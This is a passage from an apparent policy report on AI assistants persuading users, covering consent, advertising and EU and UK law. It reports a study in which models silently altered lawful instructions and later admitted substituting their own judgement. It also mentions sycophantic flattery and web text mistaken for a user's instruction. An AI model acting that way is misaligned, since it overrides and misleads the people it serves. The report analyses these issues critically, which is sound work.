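Marta's permission covers only influence on Marta, so it does not entitle the assistant to pressure her flatmate into paying more of the rent, or to help her reach £150 by withholding child maintenance. Lang considers the harder case of a sincere eugenicist who asks a personal adviser for help to live up to that ideal. Lang proposes excluding values far outside accepted moral debate, and also argues that honest scrutiny tends to weaken bad values. Nobody has shown that it does, and a skilled adviser might instead help the eugenicist build a better case. Gârbacea wants universal safety limits with room for individual variation inside them, and Kirk and colleagues likewise recommend a hierarchy of limits based on risk. Under both proposals, somebody other than the user is responsible for the outer limits.

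A crisis can turn a good goal into a harmful one. If Marta loses her job, an assistant that keeps urging her to save may leave her unable to pay her rent. If she becomes manic, she may authorise the assistant to talk her into investing everything she has. In either case, the assistant should suspend the persuasion and, if her safety is at risk, direct her to people who can help. Suspending a plan requires much less confidence about her interests than replacing it does.

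Children's aims change quickly, and adults set many of them. A 15-year-old saving for a bicycle could use a milder version of Marta's plan, with a shorter period and no appeals to fear. But if a parent tells the assistant to talk the child out of a friendship, the parent is directing the persuasion, regardless of whose name is on the account. The parent may have good reasons, but the child should still be able to see who set the goal.

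Adults can also end up with goals that someone else planted. A bank might preset a goal of saving £150 a month in its own low-interest account and invite Marta to click "accept". A controlling partner might type a goal into her phone. A web page might contain text that the assistant mistakes for her instruction. A log of when and how each goal was entered would help to identify goals that came from the web page and perhaps those from the partner. The bank's goal is harder to deal with because Marta did accept it, so the assistant should ask her to state the aim in her own words before treating it as hers. Whether her click would count as legal consent is a separate question.

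An assistant has less room to serve a sponsor when the user states a clear aim, as happened when customers asked for the cheapest acceptable flight. Firm instructions from the provider would still override that aim.

### How OpenAI ranks the user's wishes

OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls the first value the foundation.

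In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old and found the chain of command, from OpenAI through developers to users, fundamentally unchanged.

| Level | Who can change it | What it would mean for Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Root-level rules | Only OpenAI, through the Spec | She cannot switch off the firm limits |
| Developer instructions | The business that builds the product | A bank's savings app could restrict her to the bank's own accounts |
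| User-level principles | The user, by saying so | She can ask for one-sided encouragement to save |
| Guidelines | The user, even by implication | The model can pick up the tone she likes from context |

Users have to ask explicitly for a one-sided approach. Newsroom America reports that the model should not infer this preference by guessing what users want to hear. This suits goals that users set themselves, because their stated choice counts for more than the system's guess.

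The new Spec also addresses the conflict between a person's selves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise such considerations and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user may eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This is close to Lang's co-reasoning. It also fits the concert evening well, since the assistant would remind Marta of her reasons and then cancel the transfer if she insisted.

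Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of them, since most people would welcome a warning. Marta's evening is harder because she has stated both wishes, and the assistant has to decide how much persuasion her earlier instruction still allows.

The boundaries may not always exist for the user's sake. The previous year's version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of its aims. A rule against discussing a risky but lawful choice might protect the company more than it helps the person asking.

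Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which flattered users even though the Spec already discouraged flattery.

### When may someone else overrule the user?

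A provider can overrule a user mildly, by adding a warning or declining to help, or much more strongly, by having the assistant work towards a different goal. Declining to help leaves Marta free to look elsewhere. If the assistant pursues a different goal without telling her, she loses that freedom, because she thinks she already has the help she asked for.

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) measured how often models make such silent changes. AlShikh gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the request without flagging it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh pressed the Claude models about 65 of these changes, they admitted in 75.4% of cases that they had substituted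 their own judgement.

These were office tasks, so the rates may not carry over to personal goals, and some of the changes may have improved the documents. The problem is that the user didn't know about them. If £150 seemed too strict, the assistant could tell Marta so. If it instead aimed for £100 without telling her and reported that she was on track, the assistant would be directing its own persuasion.

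In its earlier account of the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. That leaves little room for a model to choose goals for its users. A provider can reasonably refuse to help with serious harm to others, and can pause a plan when the user is in danger. It has a much weaker claim to choose a healthy adult's goals, since it has no mandate from the public and often earns money from the choice.

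Public authorities have a better claim in some cases. A vaccination campaign protects people other than the user, and voters can remove the government behind it. An authority could pay for a labelled message, as any advertiser might. It could also require assistants to give accurate information when someone asks about a vaccine, or order them to steer everyone towards vaccination, whatever goals users had set. The last option would create a channel that a later government could use to influence voters before an election.

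A health authority would probably gain little by keeping such a vaccine campaign secret, judging by Velez and colleagues' covert arguments about basic income, which had little effect. Vaccines may differ from economic policy, but people who discovered the campaign might also lose trust in medical advice.

An authority that overrules users should therefore act through a published rule, aim to prevent serious harm, and have the assistant disclose each intervention as it happens. Suppose a smoker has told the assistant never to mention the dangers of smoking, and then asks where to buy cheap cigarettes. A law could require the assistant to show the warning printed on the packet, under the authority's name. It should not let the authority use the assistant's record of the smoker's fears to press them to promise to quit. If the tap water is contaminated, the assistant should pass on the alert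 even to someone who has turned off all health advice, because anyone who misses it could be poisoned.

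## What can a user's consent authorise?

Suppose Marta's bank offers her a ready-made goal of saving £150 a month, and she clicks "accept". The savings app then has to store what she tells it. It may also work out from her messages that she is anxious about money, use that to choose which of the bank's loans to advertise to her, and press her to take one on an evening when she is unlikely to refuse. She could welcome the storage but object to the inference, the targeted advertising and the pressure.

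| What a user might agree to | In Marta's case | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Storing data | The app keeps her messages and payments | What the bank may conclude from them |
| Inferring traits | Software labels her anxious about money | What the bank may use the label for |
| Choosing ads | The label decides which loan she sees | When and how hard the app may promote it |
| Being influenced in a given way | The app may remind her of her own reasons | Whether it may also frighten or flatter her |

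A user who has turned off memory may still see an ad that depends on something the system has inferred about them. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the US advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, describes systems that infer something about a person in the moment, act on it and discard it.

### The conditions for valid consent

The EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set nearly the same conditions for consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must give it through a clear action, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. The company must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and must make consent as easy to withdraw as to give.

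Marta's click is a clear action, but it probably fails the other conditions for consent to the loan advertising. Her consent isn't specific, because one button covered both the ads and the savings reminders. If the bank never mentioned the label, she wasn't informed. And if she couldn't save through the app without accepting the ads, her consent was hardly free, since the app doesn't need the ads to move her money.

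However, the bank might not need her consent, because consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. A company may also use data if it needs the data to perform a contract, or for its "legitimate interests", which Digiday describes as a broader and more contested ground. To rely on legitimate interests, a company has to identify the interest, show that it needs the data and weigh the interest against the effect on the person.

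Valid consent doesn't make every use of personal data lawful, because the use must also be fair. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commission (still known as the ICO), advised the government on advertising in May 2026. It explained that a use is fair if people would reasonably expect it and it does not harm them without justification. The ICO thinks companies will find it very hard to show that extensive, intrusive profiling is fair.

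### A separate rule for devices

In the UK, Regulation 6 of the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 (PECR) also forbids companies from storing or reading information, personal or not, on someone's phone or computer unless an exception applies. Consent is one exception, and the ICO advises that none of the other five covers advertising. A company must satisfy PECR first and then, if it handles personal data, the UK GDPR. In 2025 Parliament added exceptions for purposes such as analytics, but not for advertising, and raised the fines 35-fold, according to Rijo's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2026).

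The device rule suits cookies better than conversations. Marta types her worries into the app herself, and the provider stores its record of them on its own servers. PECR may therefore not cover the most revealing part of a user model, even though it covers reading a trivial setting on her phone to choose an ad.

The ICO also thinks companies have little reason to develop more private forms of advertising if every form needs the same consent. It would prefer an exception for ads chosen using basic device information, the time, the city or region, and the broad subject of what a person is viewing. Behavioural advertising, which relies on tracking and profiling people, would still need consent. The government has to decide whether to change the law.

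The breadth of the categories would matter a great deal in a chat. ICO (2026), a summary of responses to a consultation, gives the example of using "car accessories and parts" instead of "Ford Focus headlamp". The equivalent for an assistant would be "mattresses" instead of "mattresses for someone with chronic back pain".

### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

Information about a person's back pain is health data, which belongs to the special categories. A company that uses such data needs one of the ordinary legal grounds and a further condition. For advertising, the realistic condition is explicit consent, meaning the person expressly states their agreement. A company's legitimate interests are not among the further conditions.

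People often reveal such data without stating it. Someone who asks for restaurants that open at sunset during Ramadan has probably revealed their religion, and someone who asks whether grapefruit is safe with a named heart drug has probably revealed an illness. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that information from which a person's sexual orientation could be deduced, such as a spouse's name, counted as special category data.

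The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warns that AI agents may infer sensitive data incidentally, and that this would trigger both requirements. The ICO is concerned that companies could use an inferred disability, ethnicity or sexual orientation to personalise ads.

Consent works badly here because the provider can't ask permission to handle a fact it hasn't yet learned, and by the time it can ask about a specific fact, it has already made the inference. It could ask in advance for permission to use anything sensitive that comes up, but that request would hardly be specific. The ICO lists overly broad purposes among the new risks of AI agents, because a company that offers a general-purpose agent is tempted to define its purposes just as broadly.

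A system has to recognise sensitive subjects in order to avoid them. To keep ads away from a conversation about depression, OpenAI's software must classify the conversation as about mental health. That is a much better use of the inference than selling something with it, but the need for it would make a simple ban on inferring sensitive traits hard to apply.

### What the UK regulator expects of AI advertising

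In November 2026 the ICO published *AdTech 3.0*, a report on how these rules apply to advertising that uses LLMs and AI agents. Its central finding is that the technology creates no new set of data protection requirements, although it can change how companies need to understand and apply the existing ones.

The ICO warns that a system may combine conversations with behaviour and other signals to infer things a person never provided and would not expect it to work out. It expects companies to know what information enters their systems and which inferences affect the choice of ads, including any that involve special category data. This is demanding because a company that tells a model to maximise clicks may not know that the model has found a proxy for illness. Under the ICO's position, the company is still responsible, and it cannot transfer that responsibility to an agent that runs the campaign.

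The ICO expects people to be able to recognise an ad and understand how their prompt, their earlier use or an inferred interest may have affected it. Companies should automatically pass consent and its withdrawal to every firm in the chain. If Marta withdraws her consent, the firm that supplied the bank's advertising software should also stop using her data.

The ICO also expects companies to get evidence from their suppliers about where data comes from, what it is for and who controls it, rather than rely on a label or a contract clause alone.

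This approach can start without waiting for a new law, but companies have been breaking the existing rules for years. In its May advice, the ICO reported that many problems it had identified in online advertising in 2019 still existed, including invalid consent and the use of special category data without explicit consent. AI chatbots seem to have started no better. In the Spanish tests, most third-party services stayed active after users refused cookies. Rijo reports that Spain's data protection authority has sought an EU review.

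### OpenAI's three modes in Europe

OpenAI, for example, divides its uses of data between these legal grounds in its rollout of ads in Europe. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, covers the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It gives people on the cheaper plans three options.

| Mode | Data used to choose ads | Legal ground | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised ads | Current and past chats, ads viewed or clicked, information from advertisers | Consent | None |
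| Generic ads | Current chat, location, time of day, type of device | Legitimate interests | None |
| Free plan without ads | None | None needed | Fewer messages; no image generation or deep research |

To avoid ads, people who pay for Go must either drop back to the Free plan, which has an ad-free version, or pay more for Plus. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT ads hit Europe on Monday, but not the personalized kind* reported that the personalised mode was not available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland at launch, so users there had nothing to consent to yet.

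British users may have seen ads before the policy explained them. PPC Land (2026) reports that ads first appeared in the UK on 6 June and that the version of the policy dated 4 June did not mention advertising. If that version covered the UK, as the present one does, the gap lasted eleven weeks.

OpenAI relies on consent to personalise ads in ChatGPT, but it personalises the rest of the service on the grounds of contract and legitimate interests, so consent covers less than users might assume. When ChatGPT recommends a flash because it remembers the user's camera, OpenAI does not claim to have consent for that. It would need consent to use the same memory to choose a camera ad. The law therefore gives users a clearer right to refuse personalised ads than personalised answers, although people are more likely to trust the answers.

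"Generic" ads ignore past chats but still depend on the current one, which can reveal far more than a page on a news site. Legitimate interests cannot justify using health data for advertising, so the generic mode is lawful only if OpenAI's filter for sensitive subjects works. In the UK, OpenAI would also need consent under PECR for any information it reads from a phone to choose an ad, even a generic one. Some details, such as the type of device, reach a service automatically with every request, so how far the rule applies depends on how the app collects them.

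On its help page, OpenAI also doesn't explain whether the filter stops a conversation about personal health from influencing an ad next to a later chat about something else. In its policy, it asks for "your consent" to use past chats but doesn't mention explicit consent. OpenAI may word the request that users eventually see more carefully. It could avoid the problem by excluding sensitive chats from advertising altogether.

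Cornelißen (2026) notes in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI also relies on legitimate interests to measure ads and report on them to advertisers. Cornelißen adds that the policy reflects OpenAI's own view of the law, and that no regulator or court had ruled on that view as of August.

### Is the choice free?

European regulators have argued for years over a cruder choice known as "consent or pay", in which a website offers only personalised ads or a paid subscription. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, found that most versions did not produce freely given consent and recommended a free alternative without behavioural advertising, according to PPC Land.

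OpenAI users who refuse ad personalisation can take generic ads instead, and neither the policy nor the help page attaches extra limits to that mode. As written, this comes close to what the Board recommended. PPC Land asks whether OpenAI's free plan without ads is a real alternative or is poor enough to put pressure on users. That plan's reduced limits matter more to someone who doesn't want a private conversation used for advertising at all, because that person must either accept them or pay.

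Much will depend on how OpenAI words and presents the request. PPC Land cites research that found consent rates of 99% to 99.9% on European sites with payment barriers. In a 2024 ICO survey, 56% of British adults said they would rather give companies less information and see less relevant ads. The figures come from different people and questions, but the gap suggests that nearly everyone on those sites consents mostly because refusing costs money.

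People also don't always understand what they have accepted. In the ICO's research on consent or pay, about 20% of participants did not know what the options meant for their data. Fewer than half of those who consented in a simulation realised that the site could share their data with third parties. OpenAI promises to keep chats from advertisers, so its users have less to understand about data sharing. But they would still need to know that advertisers can send OpenAI information about users' purchases.

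The ICO's research also offers some support for OpenAI's approach. People in its discussion groups were more comfortable with a service they trusted using their activity there to show ads, even somewhat personalised ones, than with their data going elsewhere. In its survey, 76% agreed that websites have to make money somehow.

### Agreeing to a method of persuasion

A person who accepts personalised ads has agreed to a use of their data, but not to any particular way of being persuaded, and the GDPR contains no separate consent for that. Participants in one ICO study accepted targeted advertising as a fact of life, but thought it could be abusive if it relied on signs that someone was at risk or easily influenced. They evidently saw a difference between choosing an ad because someone likes hiking and choosing it because someone is lonely.

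Kopp argues that AI systems are starting to personalise the sales technique as well as the product, leading with scarcity, popularity or emotion according to what has worked on each user before. It is hard to see how users could give informed consent to such a system, because the provider can't describe a technique its software has yet to discover. Users would learn almost nothing from a general warning that the system "may adapt how it communicates".

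Marta's savings plan avoids this problem because it lists the methods she permits and forbids the rest. A provider could seek consent in the same way. It could ask whether it may send reminders or mention a user's health worries, and treat any new technique as forbidden until the user approves it. Users would tire of long lists, so the provider would have to group methods into a few plain categories.

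Even then, consent protects people only while they can withdraw it. If a companion chatbot makes a lonely user dread losing its approval, the user may struggle to end the arrangement even when the button for doing so is easy to find. A similar problem arises if the assistant itself asks for consent. In the bookshop experiment, an assistant instructed to persuade changed far more choices than the search page did, so a friendly request during a conversation might obtain many more agreements than a banner would. Nobody seems to have tested this, but asking on a neutral screen outside the conversation would be a sensible precaution.

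### Children

A child is less able than an adult to judge any of these requests. Under the EU's GDPR, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, and younger children need a parent's agreement. Countries may lower the limit to 13, as the UK has done. These limits concern data, and a 13-year-old who can lawfully accept cookies may not recognise a sales pitch from a chatbot that seems like a friend.

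Parental consent is a weak safeguard if parents don't know that their children use AI chatbots. Kopp reports that 64% of American teenagers have used them and 30% use them daily, but only about half of parents know that their teenagers do.

Kopp divides commercial AI into six layers: collecting data, profiling, targeting, generating content, conversing and measuring the result. The measurements feed back into data collection, so the system can use what sold a game to one child to improve its next attempt. Consent covers this loop badly because much of it doesn't depend on the child's own data. Software can learn from millions of other people which messages appeal to teenagers, then deliver those messages to whoever responds. The company never needs to ask anyone's age, and no parent is asked for consent.

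Kopp's account is advocacy, and some of its findings are tentative. For example, Kopp classes seven of nine companies as "confirmed or likely" to advertise inside AI chats or to use chats to target ads elsewhere. Kopp's claim that privacy law doesn't cover inferences made in the moment also fits American law better than European law. The GDPR applies to any use of personal data, however brief, but its rights to see, correct and delete data are of little use once the system has discarded the inference.

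OpenAI mostly avoids the question of children's consent by excluding them. It bars under-13s, requires parental permission for older minors and shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to anyone under 18. This is a better rule than asking a 14-year-old to weigh up personalised advertising. But it depends on age prediction, so OpenAI has to profile both adults and children to find out whom to protect. When the prediction is wrong, a teenager may receive an adult's consent request. When someone hasn't logged in, OpenAI has no account to check, so it shows only ads suitable for all ages, which implies that children may see some of them.

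### Who inherits a user model?

Users who consent also assume that the company asking for their consent will continue to exist. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented companions and characters, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips points out that the company had collected a vast number of sensitive conversations, some with very young users, and that this data might now be sold or licensed. Phillips, a legal scholar who has studied consumer genetic testing, compares the case with 23andMe, a DNA-testing company that also entered bankruptcy holding some of its customers' most intimate data.

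A sale could exclude the accounts and data of under-18s, but that would protect only those the company has identified as children. A 12-year-old who gave a false date of birth may appear in the records as an adult. The chats may also contain facts about friends, parents and former partners, who never consented.

If AI characters were sold to another company, they might look and sound the same to an adult user, but the buyer would decide what they were for. It could use what people had confided before the sale to introduce advertising or train the characters to prolong conversations. Under the GDPR, consent is informed only if a person knows which company they are dealing with, so the buyer could not assume that old consents covered its own new purposes. It might still try to rely on legitimate interests, a legal basis that does not require consent.

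Other providers could pass on their users' data too. OpenAI states in its European policy that in a bankruptcy or reorganisation it may disclose personal data to potential buyers and transfer it to a successor "along with other assets". Users can delete their chats and memories, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days, but users would have to know that a sale was coming and act before it happened.

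A court or regulator could go further and require the buyer to take over the service without the chat histories, then ask each user whether to transfer theirs. Many people who once confided in a chatbot have since stopped using it and will never see the request, so the important decision is what to do with the chats of users who don't reply. Deleting those chats would reduce what creditors receive from the sale, but keeping them would treat a failure to reply as consent.

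## What do current laws forbid and require?

Suppose a user called Dana tells an AI assistant about a divorce in the spring and about €9,000 of credit-card debt in the summer. In November, Dana asks how to cover the rent. The assistant, which remembers both facts, recommends a €3,000 loan from a lender that pays the assistant's provider €120 for every borrower it sends. Everything the assistant writes about the loan is true, but it doesn't mention the commission or a credit union that would have lent Dana the same sum for €300 less.

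The EU has a law against AI manipulation, but it is poorly suited to personalised persuasion. Older rules against unfair selling are better suited to it in the EU, the UK and the United States, mainly because enforcers can often use them without proving serious harm.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation, and a company that breaches it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. According to *Chapter II*, an independent online guide to the Act, the ban applies equally to providers and to the businesses that use their systems, and a user's consent cannot make a prohibited practice lawful.

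The Act lists conditions but does not define manipulation. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that a system is prohibited only if it meets all of them. The Act's wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, can be divided into four conditions.

| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Does Dana's case meet it? |
|---|---|
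| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguably, because it hid the commission |
| It aims to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, or has that effect | Probably, if people would have compared lenders had they known |
| It thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Hard to show for Dana alone |
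| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful at €300 |

Subliminal techniques use sounds or images too brief or faint to notice. Dana can read every word, so none of it is subliminal, and only the hidden commission could seriously be considered a prohibited technique. The ban also covers systems that merely have a distorting effect, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban as applying even without intent to manipulate. On that reading, it could cover a model that had learned from clicks which debtors give in most easily.

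Nobody can observe what Dana would have done in November without the recommendation. But the Act also protects groups, and a provider that repeated the e-book experiment with loans would have good evidence of how many people borrowed because of the persuasion.

### Why ordinary steering usually escapes

Most sponsored recommendations do not meet the Act's condition of significant harm. Overpaying by €20 for a tyre is hardly a large enough loss. The Act's preamble describes such harms as sufficiently important adverse effects on health or financial interests, and adds that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

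The fullest official explanation is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes. The guidelines cover financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury, and take into account how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone and how vulnerable the affected people are. In Dana's case, €300 would probably not be enough harm. A loan Dana couldn't repay, leading to eviction, would be a much stronger case.

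An enforcer might instead add up the losses, since the ban mentions significant harm to a "group of persons". If 100,000 people each overpaid by €300, they would lose €30 million in total. But if small losses were always added up, nearly any successful misleading advertisement would count as causing significant harm, which is hard to reconcile with the preamble.

According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines do not treat advertising that AI personalises to users' preferences as inherently manipulative, provided that it complies with Article 5 of the AI Act and with data protection, consumer and platform law. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that a company can use its compliance with those other laws to help show that it complies with the AI Act. In practice, whether ordinary personalised advertising is legal depends largely on whether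 it breaks some other law.

The guidelines also treat some techniques as unlikely to cause significant harm. Arthur Cox's examples include an AI companion designed to be more engaging without manipulation or deception, and even subliminal messages that encourage people to stop smoking. Many philosophers would call the second example manipulation, because it bypasses the smoker's judgement. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the Act's prohibition requires outcome harm as well as process harm.

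### Exploiting debts

Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. EPR, a European network of organisations serving disabled people, explains that this ban also requires significant harm. But it doesn't require deception, so a lender could breach it with a clearly labelled offer.

Under the guidelines, being over-indebted may count as a specific economic situation. Loneliness and grievances are excluded because anybody may experience them. Dana's debts could therefore qualify, but the divorce alone probably could not. The guidelines give a similar example of an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial difficulty.

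The provider would reply that it mentioned a loan because Dana needed money for the rent. That defence is reasonable if the system would have recommended the same lender to someone with savings who asked the same question, but poor if the system promoted expensive loans mainly to people whose debts made them likely to accept.

The AI Act's transparency duties are easier to apply. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that they are now in effect, after an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed parts of the timetable. The duties require that people be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system, but not that they be told who paid for its advice.

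### Does the Digital Services Act reach a chat?

Some rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sound more useful to Dana. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. Article 26 requires labels on ads and prohibits targeting them through profiling that uses special category data. Article 28 prohibits showing children ads based on profiling.

All three articles apply only to online platforms, services such as social networks and marketplaces that store users' content and spread it to the public, which a private conversation doesn't do. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 25 has another gap, because it excludes practices already covered by the EU's unfair-practices directive or by data protection law.

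The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million EU users, above the threshold of 45 million. The designation does not make ChatGPT an online platform, but it will require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks, submit to audits and give researchers data. These duties had not begun by early December. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of December, while Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the obligations to start in January.

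It is also unclear how far the duties reach beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine call ChatGPT a hybrid service, because many conversations don't involve a web search, and note that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions. They argue that the chat function may be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If so, OpenAI would have to consider whether ChatGPT's memory and advice expose people to harm even without a search.

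OpenAI will also have to publish an archive of its ads under Article 39, showing who paid for each ad and the main criteria used to target it. Researchers could use the archive to spot a lender that targets people in debt. It would not warn Dana during the conversation, and it might not include a recommendation that was put into an answer in return for a commission.

### The EU's older law on unfair selling

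The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to any business dealing with consumers, including an AI provider. As Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains, the directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that affect consumers' decisions about transactions. An authority needs to show only that a practice is likely to make the average consumer decide differently, not that anyone suffered significant harm.

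A business that hides the commission it earns when its AI assistant recommends a loan is probably making a misleading omission, because it must make its commercial intent clear unless the context already does. People who use a search page to find loans may expect that lenders paid to be listed, but they have less reason to expect that a lender paid for a recommendation from an assistant that has spent months discussing their divorce with them.

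The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Since 2022, the list has included search results that conceal paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. If an assistant's shortlist counts as search results, and the lender got its place there by paying commission, an authority would not have to show that the payment affected anyone's decision. The European Commission's decision to treat ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA makes it easier to argue that the shortlist counts, though the DSA and the directive are separate laws.

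A business behaves aggressively if it uses undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure that significantly limits someone's ability to make an informed decision. It matters whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the person's judgement. Dana's divorce can count as such a misfortune, although it would probably not count as an economic situation under the AI Act. But a single calm recommendation is hardly pressure. The case would be stronger if the assistant had reminded Dana at midnight that only this lender could save the flat.

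Credit law adds more specific duties. National rules under the EU's new consumer credit directive, which were due to apply from 20 November 2026, require lenders and intermediaries to tell people when automated processing has personalised an offer. They also prohibit advertising that encourages borrowing by suggesting that credit will improve someone's finances. An assistant that told Dana the loan would be "a fresh start" could break the second rule without saying anything false.

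### Paid and unpaid political persuasion

Consumer law doesn't cover an assistant that tries to influence how its user votes. The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires political ads to carry a label and a notice that states the sponsor, the money spent and any targeting. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people provided themselves, and only if they explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The regulation also bans profiling based on special category data, which includes political opinions.

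The regulation can apply even when nobody pays, because its definition includes messages prepared in-house that are both designed and likely to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law. A provider that secretly told its assistant to argue against a referendum proposal could be covered. An accidental slant in the model's training would probably not be, because nobody designed it to change votes.

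In the UK, certain digital political material must carry an imprint naming whoever is responsible for it. US federal law requires disclaimers on some paid online election messages but does not generally restrict the use of personal data to target them.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the unfair-practices directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. Under the proposal and a companion regulation, the Commission could investigate some cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (Xinhua, *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply a year after entering into force, so not before the end of 2027.

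Article 10 of the proposal would close the gap left by the DSA by extending the prohibition on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every business with an online interface. It is less clear whether an assistant's sentences are part of its interface or just content that appears there.

The most novel part concerns AI agents that make purchases. Busch explains in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that EU consumer law has assumed that a human makes the buying decision. Under Article 26, users would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. Dolejš (2026) describes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* an accompanying disclosure duty, meant to stop these agents from becoming "double agents".

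Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) sets out how that duty would work. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask the user to confirm, even if the user earlier chose to let it buy without asking. An agent funded by commissions would therefore have to stop and ask the user before a purchase that one funded by subscriptions could complete alone.

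Article 26 would make an agent reveal a €20 commission on a mattress but not a €120 commission on Dana's loan, because it excludes financial services. Other laws might still require the agent to disclose the loan commission, but excluding loans is odd in a rule about conflicts of interest.

Article 12 would not help Dana much either. It prohibits ads targeted through profiling that uses special category data, and ads targeted at people the business knows with reasonable certainty to be children. Debts and a divorce are not special category data. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities in its impact assessment, but the proposal leaves it out.

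The proposal would improve the general test of vulnerability. The present directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the proposal adds any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of the campaign group European Digital Rights, in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, stresses that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch. A recent divorce combined with heavy debt might meet the proposed test. An assistant could exploit one bad night's sleep just as easily, but that almost certainly wouldn't meet the test.

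Domínguez de Olazábal also criticises the rules on features that encourage compulsive use, which cover some AI interactions. The Commission rejected having these features off by default, so companies would mainly have to let users turn them off. A lonely user would have to find the setting while the assistant was at its most appealing. A separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act, may give children firmer protection. It covers general chatbots and would restrict both the use of earlier conversations and designs likely to create emotional dependence. Morrison Foerster does not expect it to be adopted before 2028.

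### British rules on hidden advertising

The UK replaced its version of the unfair-practices rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025. A business may not pay to promote a product through editorial content without making the payment clear. Hiding commercial intent can be a misleading omission, and the Act recognises that people's circumstances can make them vulnerable. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide for itself that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

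The label on a paid article can still get lost when an assistant uses the text. Dzhingarov (2026), in *Adapting UK consumer protection for AI*, points out that this can happen without anyone breaking the law, and proposes that the CMA require a standard label in the page's code as well. Software could then read the label, but the provider would still have to make its assistant pass it on.

Dana's case is simpler because the lender pays the provider directly, so the provider knows about the commission and can't blame a missing label. The provider may also be acting as a credit broker, a business that introduces borrowers to lenders, which normally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Whether a recommendation counts as an introduction depends on the details, but passing Dana's application to the lender looks much more like one than naming the lender in a list.

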